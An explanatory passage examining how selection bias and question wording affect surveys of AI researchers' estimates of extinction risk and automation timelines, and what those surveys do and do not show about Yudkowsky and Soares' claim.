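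The answers also depend on who replies. The median answer to a similar question among the audience at a public event at Harvard was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023, but that audience had chosen to attend an event about the subject. Self-selection might also affect the AI Impacts survey, since nine out of ten people invited didn't reply. If only 20% of those who didn't reply would have given a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be about 23% instead of 51%. The bias could also run the other way. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

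Survey answers also depend on how questions are worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts' framing of its question about extinction. In the 2023 edition, the share of people giving more than a 10% chance varied modestly with the wording, from 41.2% to 51.4%, as IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports. The difference was much larger for questions about timing in the newest edition. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the year was 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation.

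The surveys show that few of the researchers who replied think disaster is inevitable, since anyone who did would have answered close to 100%. They are weaker evidence for or against the conditional claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make. A researcher could also have answered 10% because they saw only an 11% chance of anyone building superintelligence with present methods, but a 90% chance of disaster if someone did.
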